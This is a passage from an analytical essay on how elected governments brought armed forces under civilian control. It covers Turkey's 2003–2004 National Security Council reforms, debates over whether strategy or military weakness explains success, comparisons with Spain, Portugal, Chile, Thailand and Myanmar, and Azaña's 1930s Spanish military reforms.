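In August 2004 the president appointed the first civilian secretary general, the diplomat Yiğit Alpogan, on the prime minister's proposal. The appointment mattered because the 2003 law allowed a civilian in the post but did not require one. In November the secretariat held its first press briefing, for about 200 journalists.

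### Money, universities and broadcasting

Parliament also tried to bring military spending under its control. Eldem estimates that a special fund outside the ordinary budget supplied about 15% of defence spending and 44% of arms procurement. A law of December 2003 brought such funds into the defence budget from 2005 and required the government to dissolve them by the end of 2007. A regulation of February 2004 let the Court of Auditors examine military spending if the speaker of parliament asked it to. In May 2004, a constitutional amendment removed the secrecy exemption for state property held by the armed forces.

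The audit reform took little away from officers in these years. The European Commission reported in 2005 that auditors still couldn't examine military property because parliament hadn't passed the law they needed, which it did only in 2010.

The reforms of 2004 also ended military representation on two civilian boards. The chief of the general staff could no longer choose a member of the Higher Education Board, which supervised the universities, and the Council's secretary general could no longer choose a member of the broadcasting board. The military had only one representative on each board, so it lost little voting power, but it did lose a formal means of watching students and journalists.

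The order of events is good evidence that the prospect of joining the European Union opened the way. In 2002 the Commission reported that the Council's new civilian majority had made no visible difference, and the next year parliament cut the secretariat's powers. In its 2003 report the Commission complained about the two boards and the lack of full parliamentary control over military spending, and parliament acted on both within a year. Without the annual reports, a Turkish government could have claimed after 2001 that it had already reformed the Council.

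The Commission was sometimes wrong, however. In 2003 it announced that military courts, which had tried 358 civilians in 2001, could no longer try civilians. It acknowledged in its next report that they still could for certain crimes.

### A government with its own reasons

The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which passed the 2003 law, had reasons to weaken the military whether or not the EU asked it to. It grew out of the Islamist movement that the generals had driven from office in 1997. Its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had gone to prison for inciting religious hatred while he was a politician in Erbakan's party. In its 1997 policy document, the Council had named reactionary Islam as the main threat to the country.

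In November 2002 the AKP won 34% of the vote and about two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Eldem writes that the party had radically changed its earlier hostility to the West and the EU, which made it more acceptable at home and abroad and gave it a respectable reason to attack the military's powers. On this reading, the EU's conditions were mostly a tool for a party that already wanted to reduce those powers. Eldem herself thinks EU candidacy created an opportunity, which a determined government with a majority then used.

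But some of the reforms came before the AKP took office. A coalition of three other parties passed the 2001 amendment. In August 2002, after that coalition had lost its majority, parliament abolished the death penalty in peacetime and permitted broadcasting in Kurdish. The opposition also supported much of what the AKP did. In May 2004, 457 deputies voted for the constitutional amendments, which needed 367 votes. The AKP had 368 seats, so at least 89 votes came from outside the party. It is hard to see why secular politicians who distrusted the AKP would have helped it weaken the army unless they wanted EU membership too.

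Comparing the two governments still somewhat favours the domestic explanation. Both faced EU conditions, but the coalition changed the Council's membership, whereas the AKP changed the Council's powers. However, only the AKP had a firm date to work towards for most of its time in office.

Three things changed within about four months in 2002: General Hilmi Özkök replaced Kıvrıkoğlu as chief of the general staff in August, the AKP won the election in November, and the EU set its date in December. Any of these could account for the bolder reforms of 2003, and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects. *TSK ve AB Reformlarını Yeniden Gözden Geçirmek*, an article on the armed forces and the EU reforms in these years, lists all three among the causes: the momentum of candidacy, a reformist and conciliatory government, and Özkök's more liberal version of Kemalism, the secular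 nationalist doctrine of the republic's founder.

### Özkök and the hardliners

The passage of the 2003 law shows most clearly how Özkök worked. *Turkey Update* (2003), published by the Washington think tank CSIS days after the vote, reports that the government sent him a draft but pointedly did not consult General Tuncer Kılınç, the Council's secretary general, whose office it was about to reduce. The draft would have left the chief of the general staff as the only officer on the Council. After private talks, the government dropped that clause and kept nearly everything else. It even added, at the last minute, the provision that made a deputy prime minister responsible for follow-up.

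In June Kılınç had warned that the previous package would encourage separatism and terrorism. On 14 July he sent Erdoğan, by then prime minister, a detailed list of objections to the new one and copied it to the president. The government ignored him, and he reached mandatory retirement age in August. Özkök reportedly asked Erdoğan not to replace Kılınç with a civilian for at least a year, and Erdoğan agreed, which is why Alpogan did not take the post until 2004.

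CSIS concluded that even with its majority and strong public support, the government couldn't have gone ahead with reform if the general staff's leaders had refused to accept it. That seems right for the summer of 2003. But CSIS also thought that Özkök, the chief of staff, wanted the army to avoid looking like an obstacle to EU membership, so his role wasn't a separate cause. Without the EU offer, a chief of staff with the same temperament might have backed Kılınç.

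Observers disagreed about how divided the officers were. Soler i Lecha and colleagues describe a liberal group around Özkök and a more hard-line group that included several force commanders and had strong support among younger officers. Aydinli and colleagues think the factions differed more over how to communicate than over policy, and that the military basically acted as one. Kılınç's letters are evidence against that view, since he objected to the substance of the law, not its presentation. Özkök was still unlike Eanes, since he bargained to keep the other commanders on the Council and, in a speech in August 2005, defended the idea that Turkey's civil-military relations might be an exception to the usual standard.

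### What is known about coup plans

Two incidents in 2003 show that some officers were angry, but not that they were planning a coup. Özkök had to deny in public that discontent was growing among "young officers". General Çetin Doğan, retiring that August as commander of the First Army, spoke of a "sinister assault against the secular republic".

The best-known allegation is that officers drew up a plan called Sledgehammer in 2003. A court convicted 331 serving and retired personnel in 2012. But according to Eldem, the Constitutional Court found the trial unfair, and the court that retried the case dismissed it in 2015 because the evidence was fabricated. The main source for 2004 is a set of diaries that the magazine *Nokta* published in 2007 and attributed to Özden Örnek, a former head of the navy. In the diaries, commanders discuss how to remove the government, and Özkök declines to join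 them. Örnek denied that the diaries were his.

There is no sound basis for saying that Özkök stopped a coup. Turkey's history makes it quite likely that somebody considered one, and the fabricated evidence doesn't prove otherwise. Özkök did demonstrably keep the military hierarchy behind a law that some of his colleagues hated.

### What remained in 2005

The most important arrangement that the reforms left in place was the position of the chief of the general staff. Since 1961 he had answered to the prime minister, and the defence minister was outside the chain of command. Laws passed in 1970 gave the chief the leading role in defence plans, weapons, budgets and promotions, and left the ministry to handle recruitment, money and purchasing on his behalf. Soler i Lecha and colleagues list four institutions that reformers had targeted: the Council, the state security courts, emergency rule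 in the south-east and the chief's position. By 2005 the first three had been changed or ended. In Spain, Serra had started with the chain of command, which Turkey's reformers had not changed.

Several other powers also survived, according to Eldem and the Commission's 2005 report:

- The 1961 statute on protecting the republic was unchanged.
- The law on the Council kept its very broad definition of national security.
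- Promotions went through a Supreme Military Council that the prime minister chaired, but the high command decided them.
- The interior ministry and provincial governors had weak control over the gendarmerie, which belonged partly to the general staff.
- Military courts could still try civilians for some offences, though they did so less often.

Generals also kept making speeches on Cyprus, Iraq, secularism and the EU. In November 2004 the deputy chief of staff commented at length on the Commission's report. The Commission wanted officers to speak only about military, defence and security matters, and only under the government's authority. It also said civilians needed more expertise in defence. Chile had the same shortage of civilian expertise.

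The handling of the National Security Policy Document suggests that the government was still far from deciding these questions itself. The document ranked the threats facing the country, and the Council's secretariat drafted it for the cabinet's approval. In January 2005 Erdoğan asked the secretariat to limit the new version to essentials. The government tried to delay it, then accepted it that October, the month the EU opened membership talks. According to Soler i Lecha and colleagues, the accepted version still ranked Islamic activism as the top threat, above Kurdish separatism.

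## Strategy or weakness: whether officers could still have resisted

Turkey's generals lost control of the National Security Council while most of them wanted EU membership and one party had a large majority in parliament. A sceptic could say that almost any government would have succeeded in those conditions. The same objection applies to the other three countries. Portugal's officers had spent 1975 fighting one another, Spain's had just failed in a coup attempt, and Chile's had seen their former commander arrested abroad. These armies may already have been so divided, discredited or short of civilian allies that any competent strategy would have worked.

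The sceptic thinks that *p* in the acquiescence condition, the chance that a coup would succeed, was already so low that officers would have accepted almost any reform.

Four successful reforms can't show whether strategy or military weakness made the difference, because anything the four governments had in common looks like a cause, even if governments that failed had it too. Governments also choose when to attempt reform. Aylwin left Chile's commanders alone because he thought the moment was wrong. If most governments wait like this until the army is weak, most successful reforms will involve weak armies, and the skill of judging when to act will be hard to see.

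### Who ran the transition

The political scientist Felipe Agüero provides the best material for the sceptical view, although he is not a complete sceptic himself. His *A Transição Democrática e os Militares em Espanha* (2000) compares Spain with Portugal and South America by who set the agenda when each dictatorship ended.

In Spain, civilians controlled the transition. Franco's regime had begun with an army but had become civilian. The generals, acting as an institution, chose the head of government only once, in 1936. In 1943 some of them asked Franco to restore the monarchy. He put them off, and by Agüero's account they did not act as an institution again for 34 years. When Franco died, they trusted his civilian heirs to keep change within limits, so they never demanded formal guarantees. South America's military governments, by contrast, had ruled directly and could set terms for leaving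 power. They banned candidates or parties in Ecuador and Uruguay, and wrote limits on elected government into Chile's constitution.

The transition therefore surprised Spain's officers repeatedly. In September 1976 Prime Minister Suárez left the senior generals with the firm impression that the Communist Party would stay illegal. He legalised it the following Easter weekend, after telling his ministers to leave Madrid in case of a coup. The generals issued a stern warning but did nothing more. They did get their way on who could serve in the forces. When parliament considered an amnesty that would have readmitted members of a secret democratic officers' group, about ten generals threatened a military reaction, and parliament dropped the idea for nine years.

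So the generals started from a weak position, but Suárez also exploited that weakness with some cunning. Their position grew stronger after 1978, as ETA's killings and regional demands made democracy harder for officers to tolerate, and quarrels among politicians and falling public support made a coup look less risky. Hardliners still held important posts. Agüero thinks Spain perhaps came closer to failure than any comparable country, and he calls it inexplicable that General Armada got no further than the antechamber of parliament in 1981.

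Agüero thinks the result depended on the unity of the army and of the civilians, public support, international factors and the timing of reforms, as well as on starting conditions. Starting conditions alone can't explain Portugal, where officers led the transition and still lost their reserved domain by 1982. In his account, the starting position affected how long reform took and how difficult it was.

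### Threats at home and abroad

Michael Desch looks for the cause in the dangers a country faces. As Desch (1999) argues in *Civilian Control of the Military*, a foreign enemy unites civilians and turns the army's attention outward. An enemy at home divides civilians, and if it threatens the army itself, it gives officers a reason to take over. He predicts a different result for each combination:

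| External threat | Internal threat | Civilian control | One of Desch's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Good | United States in the Cold War |
| Low | Low | Mixed to good | Russia after 1991 |
| High | High | Poor | France during the Algerian war |
| Low | High | Worst | Chile, 1973–78 |

When foreign and domestic threats are both high or both low, Desch thinks the strength of civilian control depends partly on military doctrine. An army that trains to fight foreigners is easier to control than one that trains to police its own country.

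A sceptic can use this to argue that reform succeeds when internal threats fade, whoever is in government. Turkey fits this argument fairly well. According to Eldem, Kurdish separatism and the rise of political Islam helped the army extend its power in the 1990s, and the main reforms came after the capture of the PKK's leader. Spain fits less well, since ETA was still murdering officers when Serra passed the law of 1984. Desch could reply that Spain kept its army out of the fight against ETA, so its doctrine stayed focused on external threats. But ministers made that decision against the wishes of some officers, so it was part of the strategy.

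Chile is the only one of the four countries among Desch's 23 cases, and it fits his theory poorly. He codes both external and internal threats as low from 1978 onwards, which should mean mixed to good civilian control, yet Pinochet ruled for another twelve years. The coding is also doubtful, because Chile and Argentina nearly went to war in December 1978. Desch reasonably says he can specify only the general conditions under which control improves or deteriorates. But a threat level that hardly changes can't explain why Chile's officers left government in 1990 and kept their main prerogatives until 2005.

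The argument is also partly circular. Desch accepts that perceived threats are what matter. In Turkey the officers largely decided what counted as a threat, and in 1997 they ranked reactionary Islam first. A high perceived internal threat may therefore partly reflect how much power the army already has.

### Votes as a reason to challenge officers

A weak army keeps its powers until politicians take them away, and Wendy Hunter's *Eroding Military Influence in Brazil* (1997) explains why they would. In the 1980s many scholars expected Brazil's generals to keep their influence for a long time, because they had managed their own departure from government. Hunter argues that elections kept giving politicians reasons to undo the terms of that departure. They wanted to spend money on roads and schools in their districts rather than on defence, and to give their own supporters the jobs that officers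 held in state firms. They also wanted credit with poorer voters for policies that worried the army, such as new labour laws.

Votes also gave them some protection, because a coup against a popular president is risky. Fernando Collor, who won 53% of the valid vote in 1989, reduced the army's role and met little resistance. His predecessor, José Sarney, had become president only because the man chosen for the job died, and he came to depend on the armed forces after his economic plan failed. Two presidents are weak evidence, but they faced much the same army a few years apart.

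Hunter also explains why legislators may be bolder than presidents. A member of Congress who gives up a local project to keep the generals happy barely changes the defence budget and may lose votes. A coup would remove the president, so he has more reason to be careful. But the same self-interest makes legislators poor at building lasting institutions of control, because doing so wins few votes.

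She concedes to the sceptic that politicians could do what won votes only because few Brazilians in the 1990s wanted soldiers to intervene and the generals knew it. She calls the army of those years something of a paper tiger, except when anyone tried to prosecute officers for past abuses. But she thinks an army loses credibility each time it makes a threat and doesn't carry it out. If so, civilians who defy those threats cause some of the weakness that a sceptic would assume was already there.

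Her prediction that military influence would keep declining has not held. She wrote that close relations with the armed forces rarely helped a politician win elections, but in 2018 Brazilians elected Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who praised the dictatorship and brought many officers into government. Politicians gain votes by confronting an army only while voters want them to do so.

### What had weakened the four armies

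In Portugal, officers did the most to weaken military resistance to the parties. They first defeated the military far left and then, under Eanes, cut the Council of the Revolution off from its troops. The parties faced little danger by the time they abolished the Council, but their opponents were weak because of a strategy that a general had carried out.

Spain's army was dangerous in 1981 and less so by 1984. The 1981 coup's failure owed a lot to the king and to the plotters' own confusion. Civilians had more to do with the long sentences that followed, because they had made military courts' verdicts subject to appeal. Without those sentences, officers could have concluded that a failed coup brought little punishment. Even so, the plot of October 1982 shows that the army was still dangerous when Serra inherited it.

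The biggest blow to Chile's military was Pinochet's arrest in London, which Frei's government opposed and campaigned to reverse by bringing him home. Elected presidents were more responsible for officers' growing dependence on them for promotions. But the army's weakness was not enough to produce reform. Frei's 1995 proposals lacked votes on the right and would have failed even if the army had not resisted at all.

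Turkey allows a comparison within one country, because civilian control rose and fell under the same constitution. In 1987, according to Eldem, Prime Minister Turgut Özal passed over the general whom the military wanted as chief of staff and appointed Necip Torumtay. As president, Özal then directed policy in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 so independently that Torumtay resigned. After Özal died in 1993, weak coalitions let the army regain much of its lost influence. Civilian strength seems to have mattered, though the Kurdish war also grew worse in those years, as Desch would point out. By 2003, because of a quarrel with the United States over Iraq, most officers saw the EU as the only serious partner left. The AKP benefited from this shift, which it had not caused, because it had already dropped its old hostility to Europe.

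Divisions among officers don't always help civilians. In *"Corrective Intervention" versus "Unfinished Revolution"*, Tzortzis (2022) compares Turkey's return to elections in 1983 with a failed attempt in Greece ten years earlier. The Greek dictator, Georgios Papadopoulos, planned a limited democracy that would have protected the military's interests and privileged position, but Greek officers wrecked the plan. According to Tzortzis, the plan failed because the Greek regime consisted of rival factions that cared about short-term gains, whereas Turkey's top commanders controlled their army and had already written its privileges into the constitution.

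The comparison is imperfect because these were dictators handing over power on their own terms. Still, it suggests that splitting an army makes it harder for officers to resist together, but also means that nobody can promise a government that they will all obey. Unlike Özkök in Turkey in 2003, Papadopoulos couldn't ensure that the Greek army would comply.

### Thailand: a weak army that recovered

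Thailand's failure suggests that a weak military is not enough for success. In May 1992 troops fired on demonstrators in Bangkok, which, as Hunter notes, divided the military. The prime minister, a general who had helped lead a coup the year before, resigned. The army then accepted the 1997 constitution, which replaced an appointed Senate, where officers had long held seats, with an elected one. The constitution also called for an independent body to allocate broadcasting frequencies, many of which the army controlled.

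Civilians did much less about promotions and the chain of command. Thaksin Shinawatra, who became prime minister in 2001, tried to control the army through people he knew. In 2003 his cousin became its commander, and several of his former classmates from military school rose quickly through the ranks. Serra had also changed the top commanders, but under a law that any later minister could use. Thaksin's appointments gave officers outside his circle a reason to want him gone, and those appointments would have been of little use to a successor he disliked.

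By 2006 Thaksin had also lost the support of much of Bangkok. His family's sale of its telecommunications company set off large protests, the opposition boycotted an election in April, and the Constitutional Court annulled it. In July the new army commander, Sonthi Boonyaratglin, transferred a large group of middle-ranking officers, and many observers thought he was removing Thaksin's supporters from important units. On 19 September, while Thaksin was in New York, Sonthi's troops took over the capital.

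The 1997 constitution probably didn't cause the coup, which came nine years later. The struggle over promotions contributed, but so did Thaksin's conflict with royalists and the Bangkok middle class, who made a coup easier by supporting it. The generals abolished the constitution, and under its replacement nearly half the Senate was again appointed. A 2008 law gave military commanders the main say over who became a general.

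Thailand therefore counts against the sceptic. Its army was discredited in 1992, and civilians had years to act. One could reply that the Thai governments were incompetent and that the claim covers only competent strategies, but that would mean competence made the difference.

### Myanmar: a patient proposal to a strong army

Myanmar's 2008 constitution let the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of the members of parliament. Amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes, so his appointees could block them. He also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy took office in 2016 and at first worked around the constitution's restrictions. The constitution barred her from the presidency, so her party created a new post that let her lead the government. It later moved the department that ran local administration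 out of the army-controlled home ministry.

In 2020 Myanmar's National League for Democracy proposed reducing the army's share of seats in parliament to 15% after that year's election, 10% after the next and 5% after the one after that. The proposal was legal, gradual and open. A majority of parliament voted for it in March, but the officers blocked it.

In November the League won 396 of the 476 seats contested, and the party closest to the army won 33. The commanders alleged fraud. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, they seized power.

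The failed amendment probably wasn't the main cause of the coup, because it took nothing from the army and the army could have blocked it again, though officers did learn from it what the League wanted. The election seems to have mattered more. After it, the army's 166 appointees and 33 allies in the 664-seat parliament had only 199 of the 333 votes needed to choose a president. Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, was due to retire within months, and many people believed he wanted the presidency. The coup came almost eleven months after the vote on the amendment but less than three months after the election.

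In Chile, Frei also proposed reforms that the military's allies could block, and no coup followed. Chile's right was a large electoral force with its own interests, so the Concertación could eventually bargain with it. In Myanmar, voters had left the army's civilian allies with very few seats. The army also owned large companies and had been fighting ethnic armed groups for decades, which puts the country among Desch's worst cases. Western governments had already imposed sanctions over the expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, so officers had less foreign goodwill to lose. The League might have done better to avoid a public vote it was bound to lose, but it is hard to name a strategy that would have made this army give way.

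### The evidence from 66 democracies

*Routes to Reform* (Kuehn and Croissant, 2023), the broadest study of the question, covers 66 countries that became democracies between 1974 and 2010. Kuehn and Croissant measured civilian control in five areas: who gets political office, general public policy, internal security, national defence, and the military's own organisation. New democracies did well in the first two but moved more slowly, if at all, in the other three, which are closest to the military's own work.

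Kuehn and Croissant divide governments' methods into robust and weak strategies. The robust ones are punishing disobedience, setting rival parts of the security forces against each other, and monitoring. The weak ones are teaching officers democratic values, promoting sympathetic officers, and appeasing the military. By this division, Serra's career reforms and pay rises count as weak, although his new chain of command made monitoring easier.

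*Routes to Reform* then tested eleven conditions that might help or hinder civilians. According to Sharan Grewal's 2024 review of the book, only economic development and the strength of civil society were statistically significant. The conditions that were not significant included the army's control of the transition, which is central to Agüero's argument, and the internal and external threats that Desch emphasises.

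This weakens the sceptic's case, but only somewhat, because with 66 countries a real effect can easily fail to reach significance. The two positive results could also be due to chance. If none of the eleven conditions mattered and the tests were independent, at least two would still look significant at the usual 5% level about one time in ten.

Grewal raises a more serious problem. The data leave out democracies that lasted only a year or two, and because coups tend to come early in a transition, many countries with the most dangerous armies may be missing. This is the selection problem again, on a larger scale, and it would make a history of military rule look less harmful than it is.

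The statistics also don't show that strategy works, because Kuehn and Croissant didn't measure strategies across the 66 countries. They examined strategies through case studies of Chile, Spain, South Korea, Madagascar, the Philippines and Russia, where several conditions that had failed the statistical test did seem to matter. An earlier conference paper by Kuehn, also called *Routes to Reform*, uses a method for finding combinations of conditions instead of separate effects. Its starting assumption, that no single condition is necessary or sufficient, fits Thailand and Myanmar well.

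They conclude that governments should proceed gradually and by trial and error. Grewal points out that they never tested whether pushing too hard, too early, leads to a democracy's collapse. He also notes that South Korea's president Kim Young-sam purged the army as soon as he took office. He suggests that success may depend on being ready to act quickly when an opportunity arises, citing Spain after the failed coup and Chile after Pinochet's arrest. Both countries moved slowly, though. Spain took almost three years to pass its main law, and Chile took nearly seven.

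Counting only coups as failures can miss other breakdowns of democracy, because an army that obeys civilians will also obey an elected leader's order to close parliament. Kuehn and Croissant examined 18 democracies that broke down, including some in which an elected leader seized extra powers. Armies that actively helped such leaders tended to be under firmer civilian control than armies that stood by.

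### How to tell them apart

Knowing what officers thought of their chances before the government acted would help separate strategy from weakness. If they already considered resistance hopeless, weakness explains the outcome in that country. If they thought they could win, and changed their minds after new appointments, trials or pay rises, the government's strategy explains it. Portugal comes closest to having a record of what officers thought, in the minutes of its Council of the Revolution. Spain's secret trial file might add a good deal about the 1981 coup attempt.

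Disputes that officers lost are also more informative than quiet obedience. Desch and Grewal both stress that civilian control is visible when soldiers carry out decisions they dislike. By this test, Portugal's parliament overriding Eanes's veto and Turkey's government ignoring General Kılınç's objections are good evidence of control. But we can't tell from these cases whether the officers gave way because they were weak or because they were handled well.

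To separate the effect of a government's strategy from that of the army's weakness, researchers would need a list of attempted reforms, including those that governments withdrew or lost, with a measure of the army's strength taken before each attempt. Fuentes's count of proposed amendments in Chile shows that such a list is possible for one country. The list would still miss reforms that ministers wanted but were too frightened to propose, though cabinet papers and memoirs may record some of these.

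## In what order governments moved, and what they gave officers in return

Elected governments had little control over how strong their armies were at the start, but they could choose which prerogative to remove first, how long to wait before removing the next, and what to offer officers in return. Portugal, Spain, Chile and Turkey made very different choices, and none had a successful coup afterwards, so there is probably no single safe order.

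### The order of the steps

The table gives dates for five kinds of step. The number in brackets shows where each step came in a country's order, based on the first real change of that kind.

| Kind of step | Portugal | Spain | Chile | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating political posts from command | (1) 1976: councillors choose between seat and troops | (1) 1977: officers choose between public office and the army | (2) 1990: Pinochet leaves the presidency but keeps the army | (3) 2004: military loses its places on two civilian boards |
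| Controlling top appointments | (1) 1976: president takes over from the Council; 1982: government proposes names | (5) 1984: cabinet gets a wide choice of commanders | (4) 2005: president can dismiss commanders alone | (4) 2004: a civilian heads the Security Council's secretariat; officers still decide promotions |
| Building a civilian ministry | (5) December 1982: forces come under the ministry | (2) 1977: ministry opens under a general; 1981: civilians take two top posts | (5) 2010: new law reorganises the ministry | Not by 2005 |
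| Changing the constitution | (4) Autumn 1982 | (3) 1978 | (1) 1989, then 2005 | (2) 2001, then 2004 |
| Touching pay, courts and past crimes | (3) 1977: new code of military justice | (4) 1980: first court reform; 1984: pay | (3) 1998: judges narrow the amnesty; 2019: copper law goes | (1) 1999: military judges leave the state security courts |

The ranking takes some judgement. Chile is listed as changing its constitution first because of its 1989 reforms, but those left the commanders secure in their posts. A stricter ranking would date the change from 2005.

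Portugal and Spain both began by making officers choose between politics and the army. A general imposed the choice in each country, Eanes in Portugal and Gutiérrez Mellado in Spain. Gutiérrez Mellado told officers holding any public post to give it up or retire. Reformers objected to this more than Franco's loyalists did, according to Puell de la Villa (2011), in *Las reformas militares de Azaña (1931-1933) y de Gutiérrez Mellado (1976-1979)*. One of Suárez's ministers, himself a military lawyer, complained in his diary that Gutiérrez Mellado's obsession with a neutral army was driving him to extremes.

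After that the countries have less in common. *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain* (Olivas Osuna, 2012) finds that even these two countries, which are similar in many ways, used considerably different instruments to control their armies and only later began to converge. But none of the four elected governments began by prosecuting officers for abuses under the old regime. In Chile, judges did more than ministers to reopen abuse cases.

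### Whether appointments and a ministry have to come first

Serra advised governments to build a civilian ministry early, and Eanes started with appointments. Both suggest that governments should formally abolish the old body last, because a new law changes little while that body's men command the troops and the minister has no staff of his own.

Portugal supports the part about appointments, because new officers had taken over the military regions before parliament abolished the Council of the Revolution. But the defence ministry gained authority over the forces only afterwards. Spain supports the part about the ministry, which was more than six years old when the 1984 law removed the joint chiefs from command. But that same law gave the cabinet its wide choice of commanders.

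Chile and Turkey changed the formal rules first, and no successful coup resulted, but civilians didn't fully use the legal power they gained. Turkey's National Security Council worked much as before until 2003, and Chile's defence ministry still lacks the staff to supervise the armed services. So there is fairly good evidence that building civilian capacity early helps civilians govern the armed forces, but much weaker evidence that it helps prevent coups.

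Reformers in Chile could hardly follow the advice to take control of the top posts first, because the commanders' protection from dismissal was itself the prerogative they wanted to abolish. They could only wait for commanders' terms to end and use what influence they had over promotions lower down. Eanes could start with appointments because he already held the top posts himself.

### Patience and delay

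The acquiescence condition gives governments a simple reason to reform gradually. If officers accept one reform, and that reform lowers *p*, their chance of a successful coup, they will accept more next time. Spreading reforms out also makes officers less likely to unite against them. A staff cut and a change in the courts hurt different officers, but doing both in the same month gives those officers a common cause.

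In *Military Engagement*, the retired American admiral Dennis Blair (2013) writes that Spain's governments negotiated with the military at every step, which took longer and required some concessions to military autonomy but gave commanders a stake in the new laws. Serra, who wrote the book's chapter on Spain, tells ministers never to negotiate with generals. Blair's description better fits the years before Serra took office. Gutiérrez Mellado usually began with a few ideas on a sheet of paper. His staff drafted the rule, the general staffs debated it, and a council of about thirty senior officials sent the final text to the cabinet or parliament.

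All this consultation won him very little goodwill among officers. He also fought the finance ministry for better pay, when a colonel's basic salary was 75,000 pesetas a month and a comparable civil servant's was 90,000, but officers still turned on him. Puell de la Villa attributes their hostility to nostalgia for Franco, fear of the future and a far-right press that lied about him. Suárez replaced him as defence minister in 1979.

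The argument against waiting is that privileges get harder to remove as more people build careers on them. Gutiérrez Mellado did not reform the military academies, and Puell de la Villa thinks that, as a result, almost another generation of officers trained under antidemocratic teaching. A government that waits may also lose the next election before it acts.

Much depends on how a government uses the time. Eanes spent six years weakening Portugal's Council, while some Spanish officers spent the years before 1981 plotting.

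### Azaña's reforms and the rising of August 1932

Manuel Azaña's military reforms in Spain are the standard example of the danger of moving too fast. He became war minister when Spain became a republic on 14 April 1931, and by the end of the month he had issued several of his main decrees, including one that let officers retire on full pay. In the next two months he abolished the military's own supreme court and the post of captain general, whose holders had represented the king in the regions. He also cancelled some promotions granted by the previous dictatorship.

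On 10 August 1932 General José Sanjurjo led a rising in Seville, with allies in Madrid. It failed quickly because the government knew a rising was coming and many who had promised to join dropped out. Many officers who had retired under Azaña's reforms took part, according to *Nuevas aportaciones sobre los procesos incoados con motivo del golpe* (Gil Vico, 2009). This looks like evidence that Azaña had moved too fast.

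But retirement was voluntary, and officers who took it kept their full pay. The offer was similar to the transitional reserve that Serra introduced half a century later. By Puell de la Villa's count, 8,328 officers retired, which cut the corps by 40%, from 20,776 to 12,448. Azaña boasted of a larger cut, from 22,000 to 8,000. Shortly before the rising, he guessed that 50, 100 or 200 of the retired officers were working against the Republic, which even at the highest figure was under 3% of them.

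The plotters had other reasons too. Gil Vico traces monarchist conspiracies back to the first days of the Republic, before any reform could have harmed anyone. Sanjurjo's turning point seems to have come on 31 December 1931, when a crowd in the village of Castilblanco killed four members of the Civil Guard, which he commanded. Azaña then moved him to the less important customs guard. Many conspirators objected to self-government for Catalonia and to the Socialists in the cabinet. Ruiz Franco, in *La Sanjurjada*, adds land reform to the list.

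The 1970s give another reason to doubt that the speed of Azaña's reforms was to blame. Gutiérrez Mellado inherited an army with much the same faults as Azaña's and took more than three months to issue his first decrees, which were very timid, but Spain still had an attempted coup. Puell de la Villa thinks Azaña's recklessness and Gutiérrez Mellado's excessive caution both added to the tension. He also calls Serra's reforms much more drastic than either man's, and no rising followed them.

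The losses Azaña imposed on officers may have mattered more than the speed of his reforms. Officers lost status and career prospects, and the army lost influence without becoming any more effective, so even officers with no interest in politics couldn't see what the sacrifice was for. Azaña made this worse with needlessly hurtful remarks.

The best data concern the coup of July 1936, which started the Spanish civil war. La Parra-Perez (2019), in *The Political Economy of the Army in a Nonconsolidated Democracy*, traced the careers of almost 12,000 officers and recorded which side each took. In areas the government still held, aviators, whom Azaña had favoured, were almost 20 percentage points less likely to rebel than artillery officers. Officers whose prospects worsened when he abolished the rank of lieutenant general were more likely to rebel. The link between cancelled promotions and rebelling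 was weaker (p-value 0.089). La Parra-Pérez (2014), in *Fighting Against Democracy*, an earlier draft of the same research, found no significant effect of the reforms in areas the rebels held, where officers had less freedom to choose.

Officers who had risen quickly in the months before the war were less likely to rebel, but promotions before 1935 had no significant effect. This suggests that some career grievances fade, which is an argument for spacing reforms out. The data can't show whether the speed of the reforms itself did harm, because every officer in the data went through the same timetable.

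Azaña's haste may have damaged his reforms more than it damaged the Republic. He worked mostly by decree, and parliament approved the decrees without debate, which annoyed him because he had wanted to explain them. After the right won the 1933 election, new ministers undid much of his work, and by January 1936 the officer corps was back to 15,445. Puell de la Villa suggests that the measures that lasted were the ones parliament helped make, such as a new corps of non-commissioned officers. But by his own account, parliament passed the law creating that corps without debate too.

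### When a concession backfires

With the numbers used earlier (*V* = 100 and *C* = 80), officers accept a reform when *S*, the value of what it leaves them, is at least 180*p* − 80. A concession raises *S*, but if it also raises *p*, the threshold rises by 1.8 for each percentage point increase in *p*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.4 and a reform leaves officers with *S* = 0. The threshold is −8, so they accept the reform. The government then adds a concession worth 5 to them, such as full control over promotions, which also raises *p* to 0.5 because the generals can now fill key units with friends. The threshold rises to 10 but officers have only 5, so they prefer a coup. A concession worth *g* that raises *p* by *d* helps the government only if *g* is greater than 180*d*. The government often benefits immediately, while the danger comes years later, when somebody else is in office.

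### Money, new missions and autonomy

Pay is probably the safest thing to offer, since higher pay does not make it easier for officers to stage a coup. Spain's 1984 pay rise also came out of a budget that parliament voted on each year, so later governments could hold spending down. Equipment is a little riskier, though this depends on the type, and submarines, for example, are not much use in a coup.

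Chile's copper money was different because officers received it automatically. The law dated from 1958, and Pinochet's regime strengthened it. By 2019 it gave the armed forces 10% of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company, with a minimum of $180 million, according to the news report *Chile a step closer to scrapping copper sales funding for military*. The armed forces could spend the money only on buying and maintaining arms, and the state's auditor had to check it in secret. The official gazette, the Diario Oficial (2016), did not publish the law until December 2016.

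For nearly thirty years after the 1989 settlement, no elected government in Chile could reduce the military's copper income without a new law. When copper prices rose in the 2000s, so did the arms budget, regardless of the country's defence needs. The system lost support after journalists exposed army officers who had stolen from the fund, and Codelco needed the money to overhaul its ageing mines. Legislators approved the change unanimously. President Sebastián Piñera signed it in September 2019 (LatinNews, *Copper law revoked in Chile*, 2019). The new system still gives officers some security by planning spending years ahead, but the comptroller general now supervises it.

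A new professional role costs less and can make officers less interested in politics. Spain's soldiers joined their first peacekeeping missions in 1989, and Navajas Zubeldia credits the missions with slowly improving the army's reputation. But they were hardly offered in return for the reforms of 1984. In its defence directive of that July, the government mentioned keeping peace between nations but announced no missions. Azaña had no such role to offer. He said the army was not there to keep public order, yet Puell de la Villa judges that the Republic used troops against its own citizens more often than any regime before or after it. This gave soldiers a political role while Azaña was trying to remove them from politics.

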